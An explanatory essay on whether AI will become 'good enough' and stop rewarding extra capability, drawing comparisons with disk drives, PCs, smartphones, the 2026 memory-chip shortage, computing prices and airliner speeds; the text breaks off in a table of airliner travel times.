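# Will AI become "good enough", as computers and smartphones did, or will greater capability keep paying?

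## What would it mean for AI to become good enough?

Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then answer questions, write prose or produce computer code on request. For several years, their developers have released stronger models every few months and spent fast-growing sums to do so. Personal computers and smartphones went through a similar run of improvement, and then many owners stopped hurrying to replace them because the ones they had did what they needed. It is uncertain whether AI will follow the same pattern.

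Whether a model is good enough depends largely on the task. An old model can write a good taco recipe. A far stronger one might suggest a better salsa, but the meal would be much the same. The best models of late 2026, however, may still fail at a software project that would take a skilled programmer a week, and a company that needs the finished program would pay more for a model that could complete it. The recipe example comes from the computer scientist Colin Raffel's *When will language models be good enough?* (2026), which contrasts it with unsolved conjectures in mathematics.

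### Terms

*Capability* means how hard a task an AI system can complete, and how reliably. A system that solves a hard problem one time in six has some capability, but it is of very little use to someone who cannot tell the right answer from the five wrong ones.

*Returns to capability* are the extra value that someone gains from a given improvement in capability. They are close to zero for the taco recipe and large for the software project, where they tend to come all at once. A model that gets 80% of the way may be worth hardly more than one that gets 40% of the way, if the company has to hire a programmer to fix the result in either case. The value jumps when the model can produce a program that works. That point is the *quality threshold*, the lowest quality at which a product becomes useful to a given buyer for a given task. A bank's threshold is higher than that of a hobbyist, who may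 put up with a program that crashes once a week.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models available at a given date. A model loses this status once several others have passed it, even though its own abilities haven't changed. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Open-weight models are the cheap alternative that every seller of a frontier model has to beat, and Raffel notes that users already report that they are good enough for some coding work.

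Companies measure and bill AI use in *tokens*, units of text that are each roughly a short word. A recipe takes a few hundred. An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. It can use millions of tokens because it reads files, runs programs, looks at the results and tries again. Agents also need more capable underlying models. Max Weinbach, an analyst at the research firm Creative Strategies, said in Fast Company Middle East's *The era of ‘good enough’ AI has arrived* (2026) that smaller models handle narrow jobs well enough but tend to fail at demanding ones, even with good agent software.

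### Four things that can level off

*Saturation* is the point past which further improvement adds little that buyers will pay for. In arguments about AI the word, like the phrase "good enough", covers at least four different events:

- A task saturates when a system does it about as well as anything could.
- A buyer, or a group of buyers, saturates when they will pay no more for a better system.
- Spending saturates when the total that the whole market pays for AI stops growing.
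- Development ends when companies stop trying to make the product more capable.

These can happen separately, and one doesn't necessarily lead to the next, as a small example shows. Azeem Azhar, founder of the newsletter Exponential View, told Fast Company Middle East that nobody needs the intelligence of a Nobel scientist to appeal a parking ticket. Suppose a firm does nothing but appeal parking tickets (the numbers are invented). It sends 1,000 appeals a month and earns $20 for each one it wins. It wins 600 with its present model and would win 610 with a stronger one.

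The stronger model would help ten more drivers a month escape a fine, so the task has not saturated. But those ten wins would bring in only $200. If the stronger model adds $500 to the monthly bill, the firm will rightly stay with the old one, which means this buyer has saturated before the task has.

Suppose the price of the old model then falls by three quarters. Appeals that were too small to bother with become worth writing, and the firm sends five times as many. It pays a quarter as much for each appeal, so its total AI bill rises by 25%, even though it had no wish for a better model. Lower prices and higher spending have also occurred together in the real market. According to figures cited by The State of AI, a newsletter, the average price of a million tokens fell from about $10 to $2.50 in a year while business spending on AI rose, though the fall in price may not have caused the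 rise in spending.

Even if total spending levels off, a developer might still train a stronger model to take customers from a rival, or to sell to customers other than the parking-ticket firm, such as the company with the week-long software project. But if the next improvement costs more than all its buyers together would pay, development may end while many tasks remain undone and many customers would still like something better.

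Researchers add to the confusion by also using "saturate" for tests. A benchmark, a standard set of problems for comparing models, saturates when the best models get nearly everything right. According to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as reported by Fast Company Middle East, scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in a single year. That leaves the test with little to measure, but high scores don't mean programmers have run out of problems, because most software projects are larger and messier than a test question.

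Three questions need separate answers: whether users still benefit from more capable AI, whether they will pay for it, and whether anyone keeps building it. A yes to one is weak evidence of a yes to the others.

### Better in which respect?

A product can also keep improving in other ways after its buyers have lost interest in one kind of improvement. An AI model can become cheaper or faster as well as more capable. Reliability is part of capability as defined above, but buyers often notice separately whether a model that can do a task can also be left to do it unsupervised.

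Progress can shift from one of these to another. Berjikly's *Still So Early* gives the example of two models from the AI company Anthropic. Sonnet 4 was among the strongest models at its release. About five months later, Anthropic released the smaller Haiku 4.5, which did effectively the same work at a third of the cost and twice the speed. A customer content with Sonnet 4 had an excellent reason to switch, even though the new model was no more capable. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has considered a similar shift. In a post quoted by the podcast Barely Possible, he admitted to some anxiety when not using the smartest model available, but said he sometimes did not mind waiting for it. He wondered whether OpenAI should focus more on the tradeoff between price and speed than on the one between price and intelligence.

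Businesses seem to choose models on several of these grounds at once. The Next Web's *The AI race has quietly stopped being about who has the biggest model* (2026) describes companies that choose models by task, cost and control instead of by rank. Some of them use *model routing*, sending each request to the cheapest model that seems able to handle it. Routing is a sign of saturation for the requests that go to the cheap model, but not for those that still go to the expensive one. Companies would have no reason to route requests if they could send them all to the cheap model.

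If a weak model costs almost nothing to run, a user can sometimes make up for its weakness by running it six times and keeping the best answer. Weinbach, an analyst, raised this possibility with Fast Company Middle East but thought it beside the point, on the grounds that almost every user would rather pay $20 a month for a near-guarantee of a correct answer the first time. The article cites no survey to support this judgement, which probably holds better for some work than for other work. A programmer with good automatic tests can discard five bad attempts without reading them, but somebody who wants a letter to a landlord has to read all six. When checking the answers takes a lot of work, reliability is worth paying for, even if each attempt with a weaker model is cheap.

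### Two positions

*Good-enough AI and the commoditization of intelligence*, a short essay on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, is an early statement of the case for saturation. It has no byline, but the institute's *News & Awards* page lists it under 16 July 2024 as a post from the Perceiving Systems department. The likely author is Michael J. Black, who directs that department, according to Cyber Valley's profile *Michael J. Black*, and signed many of the neighbouring posts.

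The argument is that people do most existing jobs with limited intelligence, so software that takes over those jobs needs only to match human intelligence, not exceed it. Openly available models will reach that level soon, if they have not already. The data to train them exists, they need to be trained only once, and adapting them to a particular business is fairly cheap. Demand for training large new models from scratch should then fall, much as the pressure to buy the newest Intel processor subsided once ordinary computers could easily handle web browsing, video and email. Demand for computing power would shift to *inference* (running trained models), much of which would move onto users' own laptops and phones. The author still expects developers to build specialised and super-intelligent models, but expects "commodity AI" to satisfy most of the uses that people care about.

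In February 2025, Altman's short essay on the economics of AI, *Three Observations*, took nearly the opposite view. The first observation is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so anyone who keeps multiplying their spending can get steady gains. The second is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. Over three years that would be a thousandfold fall, compared with a factor of four under Altman's version of Moore's law, a doubling every 18 months. The third is that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". Altman therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future. On this view, there is always harder work to do, and it is worth more than the work already done.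 The essay's example is a software agent with the skill of a fairly junior engineer, able to do tasks of up to a couple of days, which a company could run by the thousand or the million. Altman expects later advances to bring faster science and cures for diseases.

The case for continued investment depends mostly on Altman's third observation, that the value of greater intelligence grows super-exponentially. Under the first observation, each equal step up in intelligence costs a fixed multiple of the step before, say ten times as much. Suppose the first step cost a billion dollars and every step added a billion dollars of value. The second step would cost ten billion and add only one billion, so investors would stop after the first. If each step instead multiplied the value by ten, value would just keep pace with cost. "Super-exponential" means that the multiplier itself grows from step to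 step. If it grows without limit, value must eventually outgrow cost, and investors would never have a reason to stop. Altman supports the first observation with measured scaling laws and the second with the prices of OpenAI's own models. He gives no figures for the third, and he runs a company that depends on investors believing it.

Value also differs from revenue. Altman writes of *socioeconomic* value, which includes everything that users and the public gain. A developer receives only what customers pay, and if the price of each level of AI falls tenfold a year, it has to earn that money quickly. Even if Altman is right that people benefit enormously from stronger models, developers may not earn enough from that benefit to cover the cost of building them.

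The first step of the Max Planck argument also has a weakness, because existing jobs include only work that people can do. No company advertises for someone to design a new drug in an afternoon, since nobody could do it. We can use the limits of human workers to estimate how much of today's work a human-level system could take over, but not what buyers would pay for work that no person can do, or can do only in decades. "Most uses" also counts uses without weighting them by value. If a small number of very hard tasks accounted for a large share of the value, commodity AI could satisfy nearly everybody while much of the money still went to frontier systems.

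Azhar partly agrees with both views. The remark about the parking ticket fits the view in the Max Planck essay, but Azhar also told Fast Company Middle East that cheap and ubiquitous AI creates new users and new habits, which eventually produce demand that only frontier models can meet. If so, AI becoming good enough for today's tasks would help create demand for more capable models. The history of earlier machines is a better test of this claim than a quotation, because the claim is about how people behave over years.

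### Why the answer matters

Developers fund stronger AI with money from customers and from investors who expect customers later. Many people who study the risks of advanced AI worry that this money pushes companies to build systems faster than anyone learns to control them. If returns to capability fall across most of the market, some of that pressure will fade without a law or treaty, and governments and safety researchers will get more time. If returns keep rising, revenue from each generation of models can finance the next, and slowing down would require acting against a strong commercial interest.

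AI might also become good enough for ordinary users while a few buyers with hard and valuable problems keep paying for the frontier. Most people would then see AI become a familiar household product and could easily conclude that it had stopped advancing, even though the strongest systems, which they don't use, were still improving. Saturation also wouldn't undo earlier progress, because once a developer has published an open-weight model and others have copied it, it remains available even if demand for the next one falls.

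## Did personal computers and smartphones stop improving once they were good enough?

Personal computers and smartphones both kept improving after their sales peaked, in 2011 for PCs and 2016 for phones. Since then, owners have tended to keep them longer, partly because they are content with their old devices and partly because of higher prices, changes in mobile contracts and sturdier hardware. In 2026, a shortage of memory chips caused the steepest fall in phone shipments on record.

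### When supply outruns demand

The best-known account of products that improve past what buyers need comes from the hard disk industry. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, used a database of every disk drive model introduced between 1975 and 1994. For each kind of computer, he plotted two lines. One shows the disk capacity of a median-priced machine each year, as a measure of what a typical buyer demanded. The other shows the average capacity of the new drives that manufacturers offered in a given physical size.

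| Type of computer | Yearly growth in capacity demanded | Drives first sold for it | Yearly growth in capacity supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframe | 15% | 14-inch | 22% |
| Minicomputer | 25% | 8-inch | over 40% |
| Desktop PC | 25% | 5.25-inch | 50% |

Supply grew faster than demand in every row, so a drive that was too small for a market would eventually become large enough, and then larger than needed. In 1980 the new 5.25-inch drives held 5 or 10 megabytes, while the makers of minicomputers (machines between a mainframe and a PC in size) wanted 40 to 60. If supply grows by 50% a year and demand by 25%, the ratio of supply to demand grows by 20% a year (1.5/1.25 = 1.2). At that rate, a fourfold shortfall, such as 10 megabytes against 40, disappears in about seven and a half years (1.2^7.5 ≈ 4).

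By 1988 the average 5.25-inch drive held nearly four times what the mainstream desktop market demanded. Christensen called this excess *performance oversupply*. The same growth rates roughly account for it. If capacity and demand had been equal in 1980 and grown at these rates, capacity would have been 4.3 times demand by 1988.

The demand line kept rising, though. At 25% a year, the capacity in a typical desktop PC would grow about ninefold in a decade, so a manufacturer that stopped improving its drives would soon have been selling ones too small for most buyers. Disk drives became good enough only in the sense that engineers increased their capacity faster than ordinary buyers found uses for it. The demand line also measures need imperfectly, because it records what people bought at the prices of the day, and some of them would presumably have bought a bigger disk if it had cost less.

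### What buyers pay for next

The book's ninth chapter, *Performance Provided, Market Demand, and the Product Life Cycle*, describes the desktop market after disk capacity stopped being scarce. By 1988 the smaller 3.5-inch drives also held enough for a mainstream PC. Computer makers switched to them even though the drives cost about 20% more per megabyte and the makers were in a price war with each other. The 3.5-inch drive's share of drives sold into this market rose from under 1% in 1985 to 60% in 1989.

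Computer makers paid extra for smaller disk drives, which let them build computers that took up less of a desk. Christensen estimated the premium with a regression that splits a drive's price into the contributions of its features. In 1986, they paid an extra $4.72 for each cubic inch that a drive saved. By 1989, when they had redesigned their machines around the smaller drive, they paid six cents for each further cubic inch. They then paid more for reliability until drives averaged close to a million hours between failures. After that, suppliers competed mainly on price, and some had gross margins below 12%.

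Windermere Associates, a San Francisco consultancy, described a similar order for products in general, in which buyers choose first on what a product can do, then on reliability, then convenience, and finally price. Buyers move to the next criterion once at least two suppliers offer enough of the current one. A seller then can't charge much for more of it, and has to find something else that customers still lack.

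Different buyers also reach the stages at different times. Around 1988, the 5.25-inch drive was a cheap commodity to desktop makers but still earned a good premium over 8-inch drives in more demanding markets. Desktop makers had stopped paying for extra capacity while buyers in those markets still would, so established drive makers moved upmarket.

### The critics

Christensen's larger theory, disruptive innovation, uses oversupply to explain why leading companies fail. Once customers have more performance than they need, a newcomer with a simpler product can win them over. The historian Jill Lepore attacked the theory in *The New Yorker* in June 2014. She objected, among other things, that Christensen counted a drive maker as a success if its revenue reached $50 million in any year. She also pointed out that the divisions dominating the industry in 2014 had led it in the 1980s. In Deloitte's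 *Of waves and ripples*, Michael Raynor, who wrote a later book with Christensen, answered that every definition of business success is somewhat arbitrary and that Lepore had not shown that a different definition would change the results. An industry can also settle down after a period of disruption without refuting the theory.

That dispute is mostly about which companies won. The growth rates of disk capacity would be the same whoever had survived.

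King and Baatartogtokh (2015), in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, make it harder to generalise from disk drives. They surveyed about 80 experts on the 77 cases in Christensen's first two books. The experts identified only 17 cases in which the established firms, before the newcomer appeared, had been improving their product faster than most customers could absorb. Only seven cases fitted the whole theory, although the scoring favoured Christensen by counting an element as present whenever the experts on a case disagreed about it. Discussing the study in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, King (2017) named airlines and surgery as fields where improvement had not outpaced what mainstream customers could absorb.

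A yes-or-no answer from an expert, sometimes about events decades earlier, is a crude measure of how much improvement customers could use. The 77 cases are also all examples of disruption, so they don't show how often mature products exceed their buyers' needs. But the theory's proponents chose these cases, and nearly four in five still lacked oversupply.

In Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015), the economist Joshua Gans called oversupply a sideshow, because a company can serve its existing customers perfectly and still lose to a newcomer. Baljir Baatartogtokh replied in the comments that oversupply is what gives the newcomer its opening. Gans may be right about why companies fail, but oversupply is central to whether buyers stop wanting better products. Gans also asked how anyone could tell that a market has too much performance when its customers differ. That objection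 is harder to answer, because we can't infer much from the median buyer's disk about the needs of someone who has just filled the largest one on sale.

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, doubted that the idea applies to consumers. Stratechery's *Critiquing Disruption Theory* notes that Christensen's examples mostly involve business buyers, who can specify and measure what they need. Christensen had expected cheaper, adequate rivals to overtake Apple's iPod and then the iPhone. Thompson replied that consumers also care about qualities that nobody can put in a specification, and a cheaper product may never be good enough on those. A note in the King and Baatartogtokh article instead says the prediction failed because consumers' needs expanded rapidly. The iPhone has held up well, and the research firm IDC expects Apple to ship 247 million of them in 2027.

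### Sales and replacement cycles

IDC estimates *shipments*, the number of new devices that manufacturers send to shops, mobile carriers and other customers. By its count, smartphone shipments peaked at about 1.47 billion in 2016 and fell to about 1.17 billion by 2023. PC shipments passed 350 million in 2011 and fell to about 260 million by 2016. They rose to almost 350 million in 2021, when the pandemic had many people working and studying at home, and were back to about 260 million by 2023. The 2021 jump came because people had found more uses for PCs. The machines had improved since 2019, but hardly enough to explain it.

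Shipments can fall without anyone giving up a device. In a hypothetical country with 120 million phone owners, manufacturers sell 60 million phones a year if each owner buys a new one every two years. If owners start waiting two and a half years, sales drop to 48 million, although everyone still has a phone and each new model may be better than the last. Sales also fall when a market runs out of first-time buyers, even if existing owners replace their phones as often as before.

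People began keeping their phones and PCs longer, although the measurements are rough. Kantar, a market research firm, found that Americans kept a smartphone for an average of 20.5 months in 2013 and 22.7 months in 2016. A 2025 survey by the website Reviews.org put the figure at 29 months. The two firms used different methods, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size. For PCs, Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, said in 2016 that the average replacement cycle had stretched from about four years to five or six. Intel made most of the world's PC processors and could see the orders coming in, but his figure was an estimate, not a survey of owners.

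People also had reasons besides satisfaction to keep their phones longer. American carriers used to sell a $650 phone for about $200 to anyone who signed a two-year contract, and recovered the difference through the monthly bill. Customers who kept their old phone after two years often went on paying the same bill, so they had a strong incentive to replace it. The big carriers dropped these contracts between 2013 and 2016, after which customers saw the full price of a new phone and saved money by waiting to buy one.

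Apple blamed this change, among others, when iPhone sales disappointed at the end of 2018. In a letter to investors in January 2019, its chief executive, Tim Cook, attributed most of the revenue shortfall to China, but also mentioned fewer carrier subsidies, price rises caused by a strong dollar, and cheap battery replacements. Apple had cut the price of a new battery from $79 to $29 for the year, and some owners evidently chose that over a new phone. The letter is weak evidence of how much each cause mattered, because a company would rather blame a bad quarter on outside conditions than on customers losing interest in its products. The battery offer is still informative, because a $29 repair could replace a purchase of several hundred dollars for an owner whose phone was otherwise fine.

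Phones also last longer. Many now survive a drop into water, and Google in 2023 and Samsung in 2024 began promising seven years of software updates for their leading models. Greater durability is an improvement, but it reduces sales, so shipments are a poor guide to whether phones have stopped improving.

Surveys of phone owners offer some evidence. When CNET asked Americans in 2025 what would make them upgrade, roughly six in ten named price and about half named longer battery life, while only about one in ten named AI features. But when someone keeps an old phone because it "still works", it is still hard to tell whether they see nothing better in the shops or see something better that they don't think is worth $800.

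### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Processors are a different case, because one kind of progress did stop, and buyers had little to do with it. A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. According to Christensen, Intel raised it by about 20% a year, from 8 megahertz (million steps per second) in 1979 to 133 in 1994. Over the next decade the annual growth rate roughly doubled, and by late 2004 Intel was selling a Pentium 4 that ran at 3.8 gigahertz, or 3,800 megahertz. If speeds had kept rising by even 20% a year, a PC in 2024 would have run at more than 140 gigahertz. The fastest desktop chips that year reached about 6 gigahertz, and only in bursts.

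The cause was heat. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor, the tiny switch from which chips are built. The power that a transistor uses is roughly proportional to

*C* × *V*² × *f*,

where *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it stores at a given voltage), *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock speed. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by a factor *k*. Capacitance falls by *k*, and they can lower the voltage by *k* and raise the clock speed by *k*. Power per transistor then falls by *k*². Since *k*² as many transistors now fit into the same area, the chip is faster and denser but gives off no more heat per square millimetre.

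This arrangement, known as Dennard scaling, broke down in the early to mid-2000s. Transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when they are off, so engineers could not keep lowering *V*. With the voltage fixed, the smaller capacitance and higher clock speed cancel out, so each transistor uses as much power as before, but *k*² as many fit in the same space. Each generation typically shrank dimensions by a factor of about 1.4, which would have doubled the heat from every square millimetre.

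Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in October 2004 and moved to chips with two or more *cores*, processors that work side by side. Programmers then had to split their software into parts that could run at once, which was hard to do with some software. They would hardly have gone to that trouble if nobody had wanted faster computers. Satisfied users were not the reason speeds levelled off, though plenty of people who only browsed the web may have been happy with the speed they had in 2004.

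The episode also makes the PC replacement figures harder to interpret. Someone who keeps a four-year-old computer because new ones are only somewhat faster might have replaced it right away if they were ten times as fast. A long replacement cycle can therefore reflect slow improvement as easily as a lack of demand for better computers.

### What kept improving

Chip designers found other uses for their transistors. They added cores, graphics units and circuits for particular jobs such as playing video, and they made chips do more work in each clock cycle. In 2020 Apple replaced the Intel processor in its smaller MacBook Pro with one of its own. The new laptop was faster, and Apple advertised 20 hours of battery life, twice that of the previous model.

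Phones also changed a lot after 2016. Their cameras began combining several exposures into one usable picture of a dark room. Screens became brighter, and many began to refresh 120 times a second instead of 60, which makes scrolling look smoother. Some buyers paid a lot for these improvements, but a person with a three-year-old phone could often do without them. Users still gained from better devices and manufacturers still built them, but many owners would not pay for every new generation.

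### The memory shortage of 2026

IDC expects shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14% each in 2026, and to fall again in 2027, which could easily suggest that people have had enough of both. The table gives IDC's forecast of 2 December 2026, as reported in Mediasat's *IDC* (2026). The 2025 prices, spending and PC shipments, and the 2026 spending, are calculated from IDC's percentages.

| | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) |
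|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Average smartphone price | about $455 | $586 | $682 |
| Total spending on smartphones | about $580 billion | about $640 billion | $650 billion |
| PCs shipped | about 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

Spending on phones rises while the number sold falls, as happens in a shortage. If buyers had lost interest, manufacturers would have cut prices to clear their stock.

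The scarce part is memory, which every phone and PC needs. In late 2025, demand from AI data centres outran the supply of DRAM, a computer's working memory, and prices surged (IDC, *Global Memory Shortage Crisis*, 2025). By late 2026, supply agreements and AI orders tied up about half of the available capacity for DRAM and for NAND, which stores files (Gangwar, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, 2026). Cristiano Amon, the head of Qualcomm, which sells processors to phone makers, said that memory supply would determine the size of the phone market (Savov, *Smartphone market to shrink 13% due to memory chip crisis, says IDC*, February 2026). At the time, IDC expected the market to shrink by 12.9% that year. In the third quarter, the shortage caused a record 22% drop in shipments, to 255.3 million phones (IDC, *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record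 High of 22% in Q3 2026*, 2026).

The cheapest phones are affected most, because memory makes up a larger share of what they cost to build. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025. That drop of about 350 million is larger than the fall in the whole market, so shipments of phones above $200 would rise slightly. Some of those will be models that used to sell for less than $200. But many of the missing customers wanted a cheap phone and could no longer find one, so the drop in sales doesn't show that they were satisfied with the phones they had.

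Demand has weakened as well. Mediasat reports that early in the fourth quarter retail phone sales fell by 22% in China, during the Singles Day shopping festival, and by 30% in India. IDC expects the average phone in that quarter to cost 42% more than a year earlier, so lower sales are unsurprising. These figures can't show whether the market is saturated, meaning that people would decline a better phone at about the old price.

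The shortage may still lead people to replace their phones less often after it ends. Some people who put off buying a phone because of the price will find that the old one lasts another year without much trouble, and they may wait just as long next time. IDC expects the phone market to start recovering in the second half of 2028, but only to 982 million units for the year, with prices still high. If memory becomes cheap again but shipments stay far below the 1.27 billion of 2025, that would be much better evidence of saturation than the 2026 figures.

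## Why did demand for computing power keep growing when demand for airliner speed did not?

The data centres that outbid phone makers for memory chips in 2026 added to a demand for computing power that has been growing for decades. Computation has become cheaper almost every year since the 1940s, and people have bought so much more of it that their total spending has risen. Airliners reached nearly 1,000 kilometres an hour in the late 1950s and have stayed close to that speed since. Flying faster would save only a few hours, burn far more fuel and make more noise than people on the ground would accept.

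### The price of a calculation

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared more than 250 devices, from adding machines to supercomputers. He measured their computing power against that of a person with pencil and paper, who can add two five-digit numbers in about seven seconds. After inflation, the cost of a given amount of computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, nearly all of it after 1945. The price fell by about 31% a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 47% a year after that, halving every 13 months. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the price kept falling rapidly when they included new types of chip and cloud computing (renting machines in someone else's data centre), though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

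Whether people spend more on computing as it gets cheaper depends on the price elasticity, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. Bayoumi and Haacker (2002), in *It’s Not What You Make, It’s How You Use IT*, estimated an elasticity of about 1.3 for computer hardware in 41 countries between 1992 and 1999. At that elasticity, if the price halved, buyers would purchase about two and a half times as much (2^1.3 ≈ 2.46) and spend 23% more. The estimate for telecommunications equipment was 0.9, so halving the price would reduce spending by about 7%.

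The hardware figure is uncertain. Other samples gave estimates from 1.1 to 1.8. Bayoumi and Haacker also used American prices, adjusted for exchange rates, and their regression removes changes that happened in every country at once, including most of the fall in computer prices. The estimate therefore rests mainly on differences in exchange rates and inflation. It also predates AI data centres by two decades.

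Business spending is better evidence. Hitt and Brynjolfsson (1994), in *The Three Faces of IT Value*, noted that the price of computer power had fallen by several orders of magnitude while spending on it had grown. By Nordhaus's figures, computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of the American capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000.

But each extra calculation was usually worth very little. Nordhaus thinks the value of the last unit of computing probably fell about as fast as its price. A firm that pays a clerk for every sum will calculate little besides its payroll. When a billion sums cost less than a cent, people will use them even for minor things, such as making a menu open smoothly.

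### Uses that nobody had asked for

Some buyers wanted a more powerful computer, not just more computing, because two computers with half the power each might not be able to handle the same job. Greenstein (1996), in *From Superminis to Supercomputers*, argues that much of what buyers gained from mainframes between 1968 and 1981 came from work that earlier machines could not do. For instance, many people could query one central database at the same time, which helped companies build new reservation and inventory systems. Improvements also led to further improvements. When a company bought better software or peripherals, its processor became the bottleneck, and a new processor then gave it a reason to buy better software.

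Supercomputers are an extreme case of the demand for more computing power. According to Nordhaus, the performance of the world's fastest machine grew by 87% a year between 1993 and 2006. An IBM supercomputer with a list price of $50 million in 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of performance as a Dell PC of 2004. Two years of falling prices would account for roughly a factor of three, leaving about a tenfold premium. Buyers who wanted to simulate something like the climate evidently thought having so much power in one system was worth the premium.

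Other uses came as a surprise. By 2000 a standard benchmark for computers included quantum chromodynamics, the physics of the particles inside atomic nuclei. Nordhaus says an expert on computer performance in 1966 would not have imagined this. Nvidia designed its graphics chips mainly for video games, but researchers found they were also good at training neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI. In the year to January 2022, Nvidia still earned more from gaming ($12.5 billion) than from data centres ($10.6 billion). Four years later, data centres brought in about $194 billion.

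Software also grew to use whatever computing power was available, sometimes with little benefit to anyone. In his talk *Web Design* (2014), published on Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski complained that a page on the blogging site Medium, essentially a formatted text file, took ten seconds to load on a recent computer. Developers add features and layers of code until users will tolerate no more, so someone with an older machine eventually has to replace it just to keep reading the same sort of page. Chipmakers earn as much from that customer as from one who has found a new use for a computer.

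### Specialised chips

After clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s, much of the growth in computing came from chips designed for a narrower range of tasks. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) explains the economics. For decades, sales of ordinary processors, which can run any program, paid for the development of better ones. Those attracted new buyers, whose purchases paid for further improvements. Engineers could design a chip that did one job twice as fast, but at their peak rate of improvement, 48% a year, ordinary processors would catch up in less than two years (1.48^1.8 ≈ 2). Between 2008 and 2013 they improved by only 8% a year, so the same lead would last nine years.

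A specialised chip made with the latest technology cost about $80 million to bring into production in 2018, so it pays only if a company needs a lot of them. Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many:

| Speed advantage over an ordinary processor | Chips needed when ordinary processors improve by 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

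Deep learning, the method used to train neural networks, suits specialized chips such as graphics chips because it involves huge numbers of similar calculations that can run at the same time. A typical graphics chip has about a third of the clock speed of an ordinary processor but does roughly 100 times as many calculations at once. Nvidia estimated in 2017 that its graphics chip ran one neural network at least 35 times as fast as an ordinary processor. Databases gain much less because their calculations don't fit this pattern, and a scientist with an unusual problem may never need enough chips to justify designing one. Thompson and Spanuth therefore expected computing to split into a fast lane, for uses that benefit from specialized chips, and a slow lane for the rest. Total demand for computing power can grow enormously while people in the slow lane see little reason to buy a new machine.

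Thompson and Spanuth also worried about who would pay for progress. The cost of building a leading-edge chip factory and developing its processes was rising by 13% a year, while the chip market grew by 5%. The number of companies with such factories fell from 25 in 2002–03 to four by the mid-2010s. They concluded that within about ten years manufacturers would have to release new generations much more slowly. Demand from AI has since eased the problem. Worldwide chip sales grew from $343 billion in 2016 to about $630 billion in 2024, or roughly 8% a year. That is still slower than the 13% rise in costs, but the new money is concentrated in the most advanced chips.

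A similar calculation may apply to AI models. A company that spends months adapting a small model to one job loses its advantage if the next general model does that job better. If general models improved more slowly, more companies would find the effort worthwhile.

### Most components are far from the best

A performance frontier can advance while most products on sale sit far below it. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) examined 1.74 million records of electronic components from the catalogues of the distributors DigiKey and Mouser. They picked 29 capabilities by hand, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each one, they set the frontier at the level that only the best 1% of a year's products exceeded, and raised it only when the top 1% of a later year's products exceeded a higher level. For the median capability, 1.46% of products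 reached at least three-quarters of the frontier level.

This result is partly due to the definition, since no more than about 1% of a year's products can exceed a threshold set at the top 1%. A looser and more informative test counts the records that reached at least half the frontier level. In the median case, only 4.35% did. In a larger set of 204 capabilities, the gap between leading and typical products grew over time in 179.

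M'Hamdi and Jeong suggest that older parts are good enough for many applications, and that changing a part is expensive because engineers have to redesign and retest the product around it. If that work cost $100,000, it would add $100 to each of 1,000 hospital monitors but only ten cents to each of a million phones, so the monitor company may sensibly keep an old chip that the phone company would replace. This explanation is plausible, but the study does not test it.

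The study has no data on sales or prices. It counts each record once, whether the manufacturer sold ten units or ten million. Nvidia's data-centre business depends on a few products, which would hardly show up in a count of listings, so the 1.46% figure doesn't measure how much money is spent on frontier products.

### Why airliners stopped getting faster

In the mid-1960s Boeing's most ambitious engineers were working on the 2707, an airliner meant to fly at nearly three times the speed of sound. According to Cegłowski, the company's "B team" designed the 747. Boeing expected the 747 to carry passengers only until the 2707 arrived in the 1970s and then to haul freight, which is why it has a hump that makes cargo easier to load. But Congress stopped funding the 2707 in 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype, and the 747 went on carrying passengers for more than fifty years.

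Britain and France built a supersonic airliner, Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. It flew at up to about 2,180 kilometres an hour and took around three and a half hours from London to New York. It burned roughly 90,000 litres of fuel on that trip, about as much as a 747, but had only about 100 seats, compared with the 747's 400 or so. Concorde used more fuel per seat partly because of the physics of supersonic flight. At cruising speed, its wings produced about seven units of lift for each unit of drag, compared with about seventeen for a 747. In 1997 a return Concorde ticket between New York and London cost $7,995, more than 30 times the cheapest fare on the route.

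The table shows how long each aircraft would take to cover 5,500 kilometres, roughly the distance from London to New York, if it could fly at full speed all the way without stopping for fuel. All the speeds except Concorde's come from Cegłowski.

| Airliner | Speed (km/h) | Hours for 5,500 km | Hours saved over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junkers G 24 (1920s) | 170 | 32.4 | |
| Douglas DC-3 (1930s) | 333 | 16.5 | 15.9 |
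| Boeing Stratocruiser (1940s) | 480 | 11.5 | 5.0 |
| Boeing 707 (1950s) | about 1,000 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Concorde (1970s) | 2,180 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Boeing 2707 (cancelled) | 2,900 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

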